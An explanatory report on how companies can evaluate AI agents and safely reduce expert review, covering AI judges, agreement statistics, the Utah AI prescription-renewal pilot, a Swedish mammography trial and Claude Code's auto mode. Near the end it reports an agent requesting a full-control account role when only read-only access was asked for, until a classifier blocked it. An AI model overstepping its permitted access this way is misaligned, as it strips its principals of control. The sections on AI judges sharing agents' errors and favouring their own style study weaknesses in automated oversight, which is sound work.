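The gap may be smaller for newer agents, since the most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Expert verdicts shouldn't be treated as the truth, because the maintainers approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had already accepted.

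Records of past approvals are even less reliable as a standard. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 717 agent-written pull requests and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. A merge therefore sometimes reflects the reviewer's work as well as the agent's. If the contract company tests a program against its lawyers' records, a summary that a lawyer rewrote before approving should count as a failure.

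Tests can also reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The test marked the attempt as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated that solution.

Better tests are possible if experts put enough work into them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 programming tasks from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria for passing them. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty program to confirm that they fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. Another limits which files the agent may change, and a language model assesses the code for qualities such as readability. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer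 would insist on.

The task writers then tested their own criteria by writing wrong solutions to see whether any would pass, and unusual but valid ones to see whether any would fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a further safeguard, which gives a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Cognition claims an 81% lower rate of false passes than an older benchmark, but elsewhere in the announcement it applies the same figure to false passes and false failures together. No outside group has confirmed either claim.

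Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. That much work is reasonable for an eval that many developers will run on many models, but the contract company has 1,000 different contracts a week and can't write tests for each one, only general checks. For example, code could confirm that every number in a summary appears somewhere in the contract, but a notice period of 30 days taken from the wrong clause would still pass.

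General checks work better on the agent's steps. The company's database records which version of each contract was signed last, so a few lines of code can check whether the agent opened that version. This would catch every summary of a superseded draft. The company still needs a reader to check whether a summary gets the meaning of a clause right.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge reads the contract and the summary and applies criteria in ordinary language. The company could build one in five steps:

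1. Lawyers write criteria that have a yes-or-no answer, such as "the summary gives the notice period that applies after all amendments".
2. A prompt gives the judge one criterion, the summary, and the contract with its amendments. It asks the judge to quote the relevant clause before deciding.
3. The judge returns a pass or a fail for each criterion, and ordinary code combines them. A summary might fail if it breaks any criterion that the lawyers consider serious.
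4. The company compares these verdicts with a gold set, a set of summaries that lawyers have labelled without seeing what the judge decided.
5. Where they differ, a lawyer finds out who was right, and the company rewrites the criterion or the prompt. It then measures the judge on a part of the gold set that played no role in the rewriting.

The last step is needed because a prompt that has been rewritten many times can fit the quirks of the 200 summaries used to develop it without working any better on the next 200. The company also has to repeat the comparison whenever the judge's underlying model changes.

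The first step matters because, as Anthropic warns, vague criteria produce inconsistent judgements. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. "The summary covers the important terms" is too vague, since a finance lawyer and a property lawyer would probably list different terms. If two lawyers labelled the same 50 summaries, their disagreements would show which criteria need rewriting before the company concludes that the AI judge is inaccurate.

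### Why high agreement can mean very little

Counting how often a judge agrees with the lawyers can make the judge look reliable even if it misses every serious error. If 98% of summaries are free of serious errors, a program that passes every summary agrees with the lawyers 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, P<sub>e</sub>, if the judge and the lawyers kept their overall pass rates but assigned their verdicts independently:

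kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose the gold set has 1,000 summaries, 20 of them wrong, and judge B in the table fails 10 of the wrong ones and 10 good ones. It agrees with the lawyers on 980 summaries, so P<sub>o</sub> is 0.98. The judge and the lawyers each pass 98% of summaries, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.961. Kappa is 0.019 / 0.039, or 0.49.

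| Judge | Wrong summaries failed (of 20) | Good summaries failed (of 980) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| C | 20 | 38 | 96% | 0.50 |

Kappa shows that judge A is poor, but it hardly distinguishes B from C. Judge C has the lowest agreement but is by far the most useful, because lawyers who read the 58 summaries it fails would see all 20 errors. Kappa counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed error costs this company $5,000 and a false alarm costs $50.

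Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. On a gold set of 100 wrong and 100 good summaries, judge C's kappa would rise to 0.96 without any change in the judge. The company should therefore report two numbers, the share of wrong summaries the judge fails and the share of good ones it fails. These stay the same when the mix changes, as long as the errors are of the same kind.

Both numbers need enough cases behind them. If judge B catches 10 of 20 wrong summaries, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A random sample would need about 5,000 summaries to include 100 wrong ones, so the company would do better to collect the errors that lawyers found at the gate. It would also need to add some planted errors, because those found at the gate include only the ones lawyers notice.

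### How often judges agree with experts

In an early test in two expert fields, an AI judge agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI-written answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, while choosing at random would have given 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

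Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in both fields. But its agreement with the psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%. The judge tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts wanted answers a client could absorb. The judge also failed to flag harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had.

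GPT-4 is several generations old, but a newer judge had a similar problem with open-ended work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and experts compared each AI-made document with a human professional's without being told which was which. The comparisons took more than an hour each on average, so OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make them automatically.

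The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. On OpenAI's measure, which counts a tie as half, a coin toss would score 50%, so the grader did about 16 points better than chance and a second expert about 21. Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't assess them reliably.

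By 2026, how well AI judges performed depended heavily on what they had to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, an AI grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, while human raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. Chance alone would produce 57.6% agreement, so the AI grader's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.91. The researchers say close agreement among experts is to be expected because the criteria cover objective facts, such as computed values and required fields.

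The results for business cases were much less clear. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with those of human experts. The judge and the expert were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of cases, and two experts were that close in only 46.7%. Yet after scoring the answers themselves, the experts rated 96% of the judge's grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable. It is therefore much easier for an AI judge to get lawyers to accept its grades than to match the grades they would give themselves.

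| Field | What counts as agreement | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | same preference between two answers | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health | same preference between two answers | 60% | 72% |
| 44 occupations | same preference, with ties counting half | 66% | 71% |
| Business cases | scores within ten points | 40% | 47% |
| Professional tasks in *MKA* | same verdict on a factual criterion | 96% | 99.8% |

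The rows use different measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In each row, though, the judge agrees with the experts somewhat less than the experts agree with each other. Where experts disagree a lot, a judge can match their level of agreement and still not be very good.

German tax law is an extreme case of disagreement between graders. For *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in tax law graded 20 statements, and they all gave the same grade to only three statements. Their intraclass correlation was 0.37, so real differences between the statements explained only about 37% of the variation in individual grades. The AI judge's scores still matched the human average quite closely, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.72 over 59 evaluations. If there were no ties, the judge's scores and the human average put 86% of pairs in the same order.

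A judge could therefore predict the typical expert's marks better than any single expert does. But a rank correlation only compares the order in which the judge and the experts rank the statements. If the judge gave every statement two extra marks, the correlation would stay the same, but the judge would pass some work that the experts would fail. The contract company needs a pass or a fail, so it should check the judge's errors near the pass mark.

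Contract summaries fall between these cases. Checking whether the notice period is 90 days is as factual as anything in *MKA*, but judging whether the summary fairly explains an unusual indemnity is closer to assessing the tax statements. The company can expect good verdicts from an AI judge on the factual criteria, and should test it with particular care on criteria about how fairly a summary explains a term.

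### Is the judge as good as another lawyer?

Experts disagree with each other, so an AI judge shouldn't have to agree with them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes testing whether the judge could replace one of at least three human annotators, the people who label the outputs.

Suppose three lawyers label the same 100 summaries. For each summary, the company checks whether the AI judge or the first lawyer agrees more closely with the other two lawyers. A tie counts for both. If the judge wins or ties on 88 summaries and the first lawyer on 94, the judge is six percentage points behind.

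Because the judge is so much cheaper than the lawyers, the test lets it score somewhat lower than a lawyer and still win. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 percentage points when the humans are experts. The judge counts as beating a lawyer if it is behind by less than this margin and a statistical test rules out chance as the reason. The company repeats the comparison for the other two lawyers, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the three.

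This is a sensible way to check whether a judge agrees with a group of experts, and it needs only a modest number of labels. But running it on ordinary contract summaries would be dangerous. If 2% of the summaries are wrong and the lawyers agree on which ones, a program that passes every summary catches no errors but is only two points behind each lawyer. With a 20-point handicap, it beats all three, and the company would replace its lawyers with it.

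The remedy is to run the test on a set in which about half of the summaries are wrong. A program that passes everything would then be 50 points behind. But the test only compares the judge with the lawyers' consensus, so if all three lawyers overlook liability caps in appendices, a judge that also overlooks them will still score well.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

An AI judge that is unreliable overall may still be reliable on the cases where it is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies selective prediction to AI judges, which means keeping a judge's verdict only when its confidence is above a cut-off. The method uses human labels to set the cut-off so that, with high probability, the judge agrees with people on at least a chosen share of the cases it keeps.

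The method estimates confidence by simulating several annotators. It prompts the judge several times, each time with examples of how a different person labelled earlier cases, and measures how much the verdicts agree. It can also chain judges, so that a cheap model handles the easy cases and passes those with low confidence to a more expensive one. A person reviews the cases where every model's confidence is low.

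Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. On a subset where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases, even when the chain included a small, cheap model.

A guaranteed level of agreement has the same weakness as raw agreement when errors are rare. The contract company should instead limit the share of errors among the summaries that the judge confidently passes. To show that this share is below 0.5%, lawyers would still need to check 600 of these summaries and find no errors, or 1,000 if they catch only 60% of errors. The judge can help choose which summaries go out unread, but it can't reduce the number of expert checks needed to show that they are safe.

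### Correcting the judge's count with a few expert labels

A company that wants to know how good the agent's work is on average can use a judge that is often wrong, provided it knows how wrong. The judge grades everything, lawyers grade a random sample, and the company uses the sample to correct the judge's average score. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method.

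Suppose the judge grades 10,000 summaries against all the lawyers' criteria, including minor ones such as a missing renewal date, and passes 92%. Lawyers grade a random 300 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those 300, the judge passes 91% and the lawyers pass 85%, so the judge is six points too generous. The corrected estimate is

92% + (85% − 91%) = 86%

The judge and the lawyers disagree on 10% of the sample. For the six-point gap to come out right, the judge must have passed 8% that the lawyers failed and failed 2% that they passed. The uncertainty in the estimate has two parts, one from measuring the gap on only 300 summaries and a much smaller one from the judge's pass rate on the 10,000:

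standard error = √[(0.10 − 0.06²) / 300 + (0.92 × 0.08) / 10,000] ≈ 1.8 percentage points

With the lawyers' 300 labels alone, the estimate would be 85%, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300), or 2.1 points. To reduce the standard error to 1.8 points without a judge, the lawyers would have to grade about 390 summaries. The judge saves about 90 checks, or about $4,500. Running it on all 10,000 summaries costs $1,300, at 13 cents each.

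The saving is modest because the judge disagrees with the lawyers too often. If their only disagreements were 6% of all summaries, which the judge passed and the lawyers failed, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The 300 lawyers' labels would then give about as precise an estimate as 650 without the judge. Improving the judge would help far more than judging more summaries, because the second term in the formula, which more judged summaries would reduce, is already tiny.

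The company can also give the judge's verdicts less weight, a method called PPI++. In the example, the best weight is about two thirds, which lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.7 points. The weight matters more when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of summaries have serious errors, and the company wants to estimate that rate with a judge that fails 75% of those summaries and 3% of the others. With full weight, the correction gives a standard error of 1.1 points, worse than the 0.8 points from the 300 labels alone. The best weight lowers the standard error to 0.7 points.

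The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the 300 summaries are a random sample of the same work. But it assumes the lawyers' labels are correct, so the corrected estimate leaves out any errors they overlook. It also gives the company only an average. A finance clerk who knows that 86% of summaries are good still can't tell whether the one they are about to rely on is good.

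### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

The judge and the agent are usually both language models, so they may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both got a question from one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

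In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved, after allowing for the fact that accurate models agree anyway. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even when the researchers accounted for how good those models were.

At the contract company, shared errors could make the judge look much better than it is. Suppose lawyers plant 100 errors in summaries, and the judge catches 80 of them. But the agent's real errors were made by a language model trying to get the summary right, and an ambiguous amendment that misled the agent may well mislead the judge too. The judge might catch only 40% of real errors, so it would let 12 of the week's 20 through, instead of the 4 expected from the test with planted errors. The gold set therefore has to include errors that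 the agent made, and the company should report the judge's results on them separately.

Choosing a judge from a different supplier is easy and may help a little, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it won't make the errors independent. For the same reason, agreement among three judges is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions. Giving the judge different information is more promising. A judge that receives the file the agent picked can't detect that the file is out of date, but one that has to find the current contract itself might.

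AI judges may also prefer text in their own style. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts on documents by OpenAI's more capable models, and they connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The lower agreement may partly have another cause, because experts also agreed less with each other about the best documents. But the grader came closest to the level of agreement between experts on documents from other companies' models, which is consistent with a preference for its own style.

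This kind of preference could distort a decision to change models. If the company uses one supplier's model as its judge and compares that supplier's new agent with a competitor's, the judge may favour the agent from its own supplier. The company could check the direction of the bias by having lawyers grade 50 pairs of summaries blind, which would cost $5,000 at the usual price per summary.

### What the company can hand over

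The judge is most useful as a filter that selects which summaries lawyers read. If it flags 14 of the week's 20 wrong summaries and 5% of the good ones, the lawyers read 63 summaries for $3,150 and catch 60% of the 14 errors. That leaves 11.6 of the 20 errors, as many as when they read the riskiest 20% of summaries for $10,000. Including losses from the remaining errors, the judge approach costs about $61,300 a week, compared with $68,000 for the risk score and $90,000 for full review.

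Those savings disappear quickly if the judge overlooks the same things as the agent. If it flagged only 6 of the 20 faulty summaries, about 16 errors would go uncaught, twice as many as under full review. As with a risk score, the company would discover this only by auditing a random sample of the summaries nobody had read.

Automatic reviewers can also waste people's time with false alarms. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. This doesn't show that AI review caused the lower rate, since people may have ignored pull requests that nobody wanted. But the paper also examined 98 unmerged pull requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI's comments were useful by the paper's measure.

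Handing over a decision entirely is most justified when the criterion is narrow and the judge has done better than people on realistic errors, as Anthropic's classifier did at blocking dangerous commands. For the contract company, that might apply to checking whether the notice period matches the clause. The lawyers could then stop checking notice periods and spend their 15 minutes on the indemnities, where the judge is less reliable.

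An AI judge applies only the criteria it has, so someone still has to notice when one is missing. If the lawyers never wrote a criterion about unlimited liability clauses, the judge could pass every summary that leaves out such a clause, and its agreement with the gold set would stay high because the gold set uses the same criteria. A lawyer who reads the whole contract might see the clause and realise that no criterion covers it.

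## What happened where expert review was reduced?

Few organisations have published what happened when their experts checked less. Three well-documented cases are a prescription service in Utah, a breast-screening trial in Sweden, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Their evidence differs in kind. Utah counts the patients whose cases a physician has reviewed, the Swedish researchers compared two randomly assigned groups of women, and Anthropic compared its users with the program that replaced their approvals.

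### Utah's three phases

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew a prescription through an AI system made by Doctronic. The system checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or label. It looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

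State and federal laws don't normally let software do this. Utah waived its own rules, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and reduces physicians' review in three phases:

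| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | the first 250 | every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | the next 1,000 | every decision, afterwards |
| Three | everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase One is gate review, in which prescriptions are held until a physician approves them. In Phase Two, physicians still judge every case, but without holding up prescriptions. Phase Three is an audit of a sample. The contract company could copy Phase Two before moving to a sample, but this wouldn't protect a patient who took the wrong pills before a physician read the case.

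The signed agreement sets the threshold for physician review at 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, instead reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

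The system must reach 250 patients and show "consistent safety" before Phase Two, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

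When the first physician didn't agree to a renewal, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
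| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician considered this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician considered this overly cautious | 87 |

In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, state officials say that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The second reviews partly support this. When the first physician disagreed with the AI, the second sided with the AI about two thirds of the time, which means many of the first physicians' objections were matters of judgement.

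First physicians objected to 9% of renewals, and second physicians upheld about a third of those objections. If the objections had been random, second physicians would have upheld only about 9% of them. Unless the second physicians were deferring to their colleagues, some of the AI's recommendations had a problem that two physicians could see.

The 97% also comes from a procedure that could only raise the figure. Second physicians reviewed the cases in which the first had objected, but not the 655 approvals, and they would probably have objected to some of those.

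The physicians who produced these numbers work with Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review, which matters because the company wants to move to fully automated refills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to make the switch soon.

The company could also "tune the system" to approve more renewals, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare, since physicians found many escalations overly cautious. It would then approve harder cases, so the 91% wouldn't apply to the changed system. The state welcomes the caution for now and isn't rushing to reduce it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns more generally of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after it has been adopted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did.

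### What 250 patients can show

By the rule of three, even 250 reviews that found no errors couldn't rule out an error rate of 1.2%. If physicians caught only 30% of errors, roughly the share doctors caught in the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, the reviews couldn't rule out a rate of 4%.

The actual record includes some recommended renewals that neither physician supported. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it consisted of 250 requests, about 180 were recommended renewals, and about five of those had neither physician's support. The true share of unsupported renewals could then be nearly 6%.

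A renewal that two physicians would have delayed may still be harmless. Doctronic rated its early disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. But physicians had approved every prescription before it went out, so the safety record reflects their review as well as the AI's decisions.

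The 250 patients also have to cover about 190 drugs. If a drug accounts for 1 in 200 renewals, on average about one of the 250 patients will be taking it, and there is a 29% chance that none will. A dangerous fault in how the system handles that drug could easily go unnoticed until Phase Three, when a physician reads at most one renewal in ten.

Even a careful reviewer can't detect some errors when working from the same information as the AI. The physicians used the information the AI had collected to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay during which a doctor stopped the drug, the AI and the physician might both approve the renewal. The contract company has the same problem when a lawyer checks a summary against the outdated draft that the agent used.

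The pilot also has no comparison group, so it can show how often physicians agree with the AI, but not whether patients in the pilot do better or worse than people who renew their prescriptions the usual way. Delays in renewal can also harm patients, and the state hopes the service will help people who would otherwise run out of medicine while waiting weeks for an appointment. However, most of the state's measures of benefit are scheduled for later phases.

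Doctronic's earlier evidence came from urgent care rather than renewals. Its proposal cites a study of 500 consultations, whose authors included the company's two founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Even an independent study of urgent care would have been weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care typically deals with a new complaint, whereas a renewal may depend on how a patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed over the past year.

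### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a physician has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the treatment still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

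The state refused a day later. It stressed that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal in Phase One, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks. This is a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it doesn't settle whether the later phases would be safe, which was the board's main concern. The American College of Physicians also objects to an AI system approving renewals without a physician who reviews them at the time and is accountable for them.

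The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May addressed the clinical argument over whether Doctronic should need a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed. A full record may also show a decline in kidney function, a bad reaction after one dose, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

The office decided not to require the full record. It noted that ordinary refills often involve little information too. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and covering clinicians often work through queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests. The office also estimated that a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of adults in Utah by one count.

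In the memorandum, the office concedes the main weakness of this comparison: a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records help most with long-term illness. The office also cites Phase One's physician review as a reason not to require the full record, but that review is temporary, and by Phase Three the system could have neither the record nor a physician checking each case. The office decided to require Doctronic to recommend that patients share their record or have a free telehealth appointment, and to ask why if they decline.

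For riskier drugs, the office proposed more expert involvement. Doctronic would have to stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The proposals base the level of review on how harmful an error would be, so the office can rule out flecainide renewals without knowing how often the AI gets them wrong.

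The memorandum also covers who pays for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and the office wanted the limit removed for renewals. At a $200 limit, checking a renewal with a 1% chance of harm would save the company at most $2 in compensation on average. The company would therefore have almost no financial reason to pay for the check, even if an error could put the patient in hospital.

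Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after launch. By then, the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. In November 2026, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* reported that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. So the published results describe a service with full expert review and can't show what happens once physicians stop checking every renewal.

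Utah nevertheless announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026 in which clinicians' review shrinks in phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In one, Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 within about a week, then checks at least 10% each month.

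The thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, which is reasonable because an error with an acne cream usually does less harm. The state also learned from the dispute. Nolla met the medical board before it received approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. HealthDay reports that the other two companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

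### One radiologist instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden reduced expert review in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

This system only scores X-ray images and marks parts of them. It doesn't plan, use tools or act on its results, so it is a narrow classifier rather than an agent. The trial is relevant because it is an unusually good test of using a risk score to decide where experts focus their attention.

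The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The two groups should therefore have had similar risks of cancer, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the screening method. Neither Utah nor Anthropic has a comparison this strong.

*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports earlier results in which the AI-supported method reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. Standard screening takes two readings per scan, so a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12. Roughly 12% of scans therefore got a second reader, if we ignore extra discussions about difficult cases.

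Finding more cancers could mean finding more that would never have caused harm, and a radiologist reading alone might still have missed dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of them correspond to errors that escape review, while others grew after the scan.

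HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard screening, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000 women each. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, and it ruled out that screening with AI was worse than standard screening by more than a margin fixed in advance.

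The difference of 11 cancers is small enough to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the two counts gives a range from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to about a fifth more. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced their total number.

The false-alarm rate didn't rise either. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to Epocrates. Standard screening found 73.8% of cancers, and AI-supported screening found a significantly higher share. Gommers and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may consider adopting the method. The Swedish government and cancer organisations funded their work.

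Routing alone may not explain the result, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the system's marks, which may have made up for the missing second reader. A screening programme that used the risk score but hid the marks couldn't assume it would get the same result. The researchers reduced the number of readers from two to one but never to zero, so the trial doesn't support leaving scans unread.

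The contract company can borrow the design. Interval cancers come to light whether or not a radiologist noticed anything, so they reveal errors that reviewers missed. The company's equivalent would be a dispute, a missed deadline or a wrong payment that someone traces to a summary. It could randomly assign half of its contracts to full review and half to routing by risk score, then count these problems in each half over the following year.

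With the figures assumed earlier, 8 errors per 1,000 summaries escape under full review and 11.6 under routing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 12,000 summaries in each group, or 24 weeks' work. That assumes the company eventually learns of every escaped error. If it learned of only a quarter of them, it would need about four times as many summaries.

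### Programmers who stop approving each action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users' reliance on permission prompts changed with experience. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, new users turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Each user decided when to stop checking, with no set threshold. Anthropic interprets the gradual reduction in review as a sign that users' trust grew steadily. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may have come from users who had always wanted to give the agent more independence but needed time to find the setting.

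The heavy users are also unusual. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent were less likely to get that far, so the comparison partly reflects who kept using it.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Many users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, or, in the terms used earlier, from being in the loop to being on the loop.

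This is a sensible way to use attention, but it doesn't show that users caught as many errors as before. Users who approve each action can object by rejecting one, so they have less need to interrupt. An agent that runs freely also gets more done in a turn, which gives the user more to object to. Users also interrupt for reasons other than errors, such as having thought of a better idea.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. It did so about twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post by ai-agent-economy. These pauses don't depend on the user's attention, but they don't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

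People also left the agent alone for longer. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, which fits Anthropic's view that users give the agent less freedom than it can handle, but fits equally well with people getting used to the agent. Turn length also doesn't measure whether the agent's work was correct.

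### Replacing the permission prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users could still choose another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

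In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to do so with a role that had full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A hurried user might well have approved it, since a request for either role would have looked like routine account administration.

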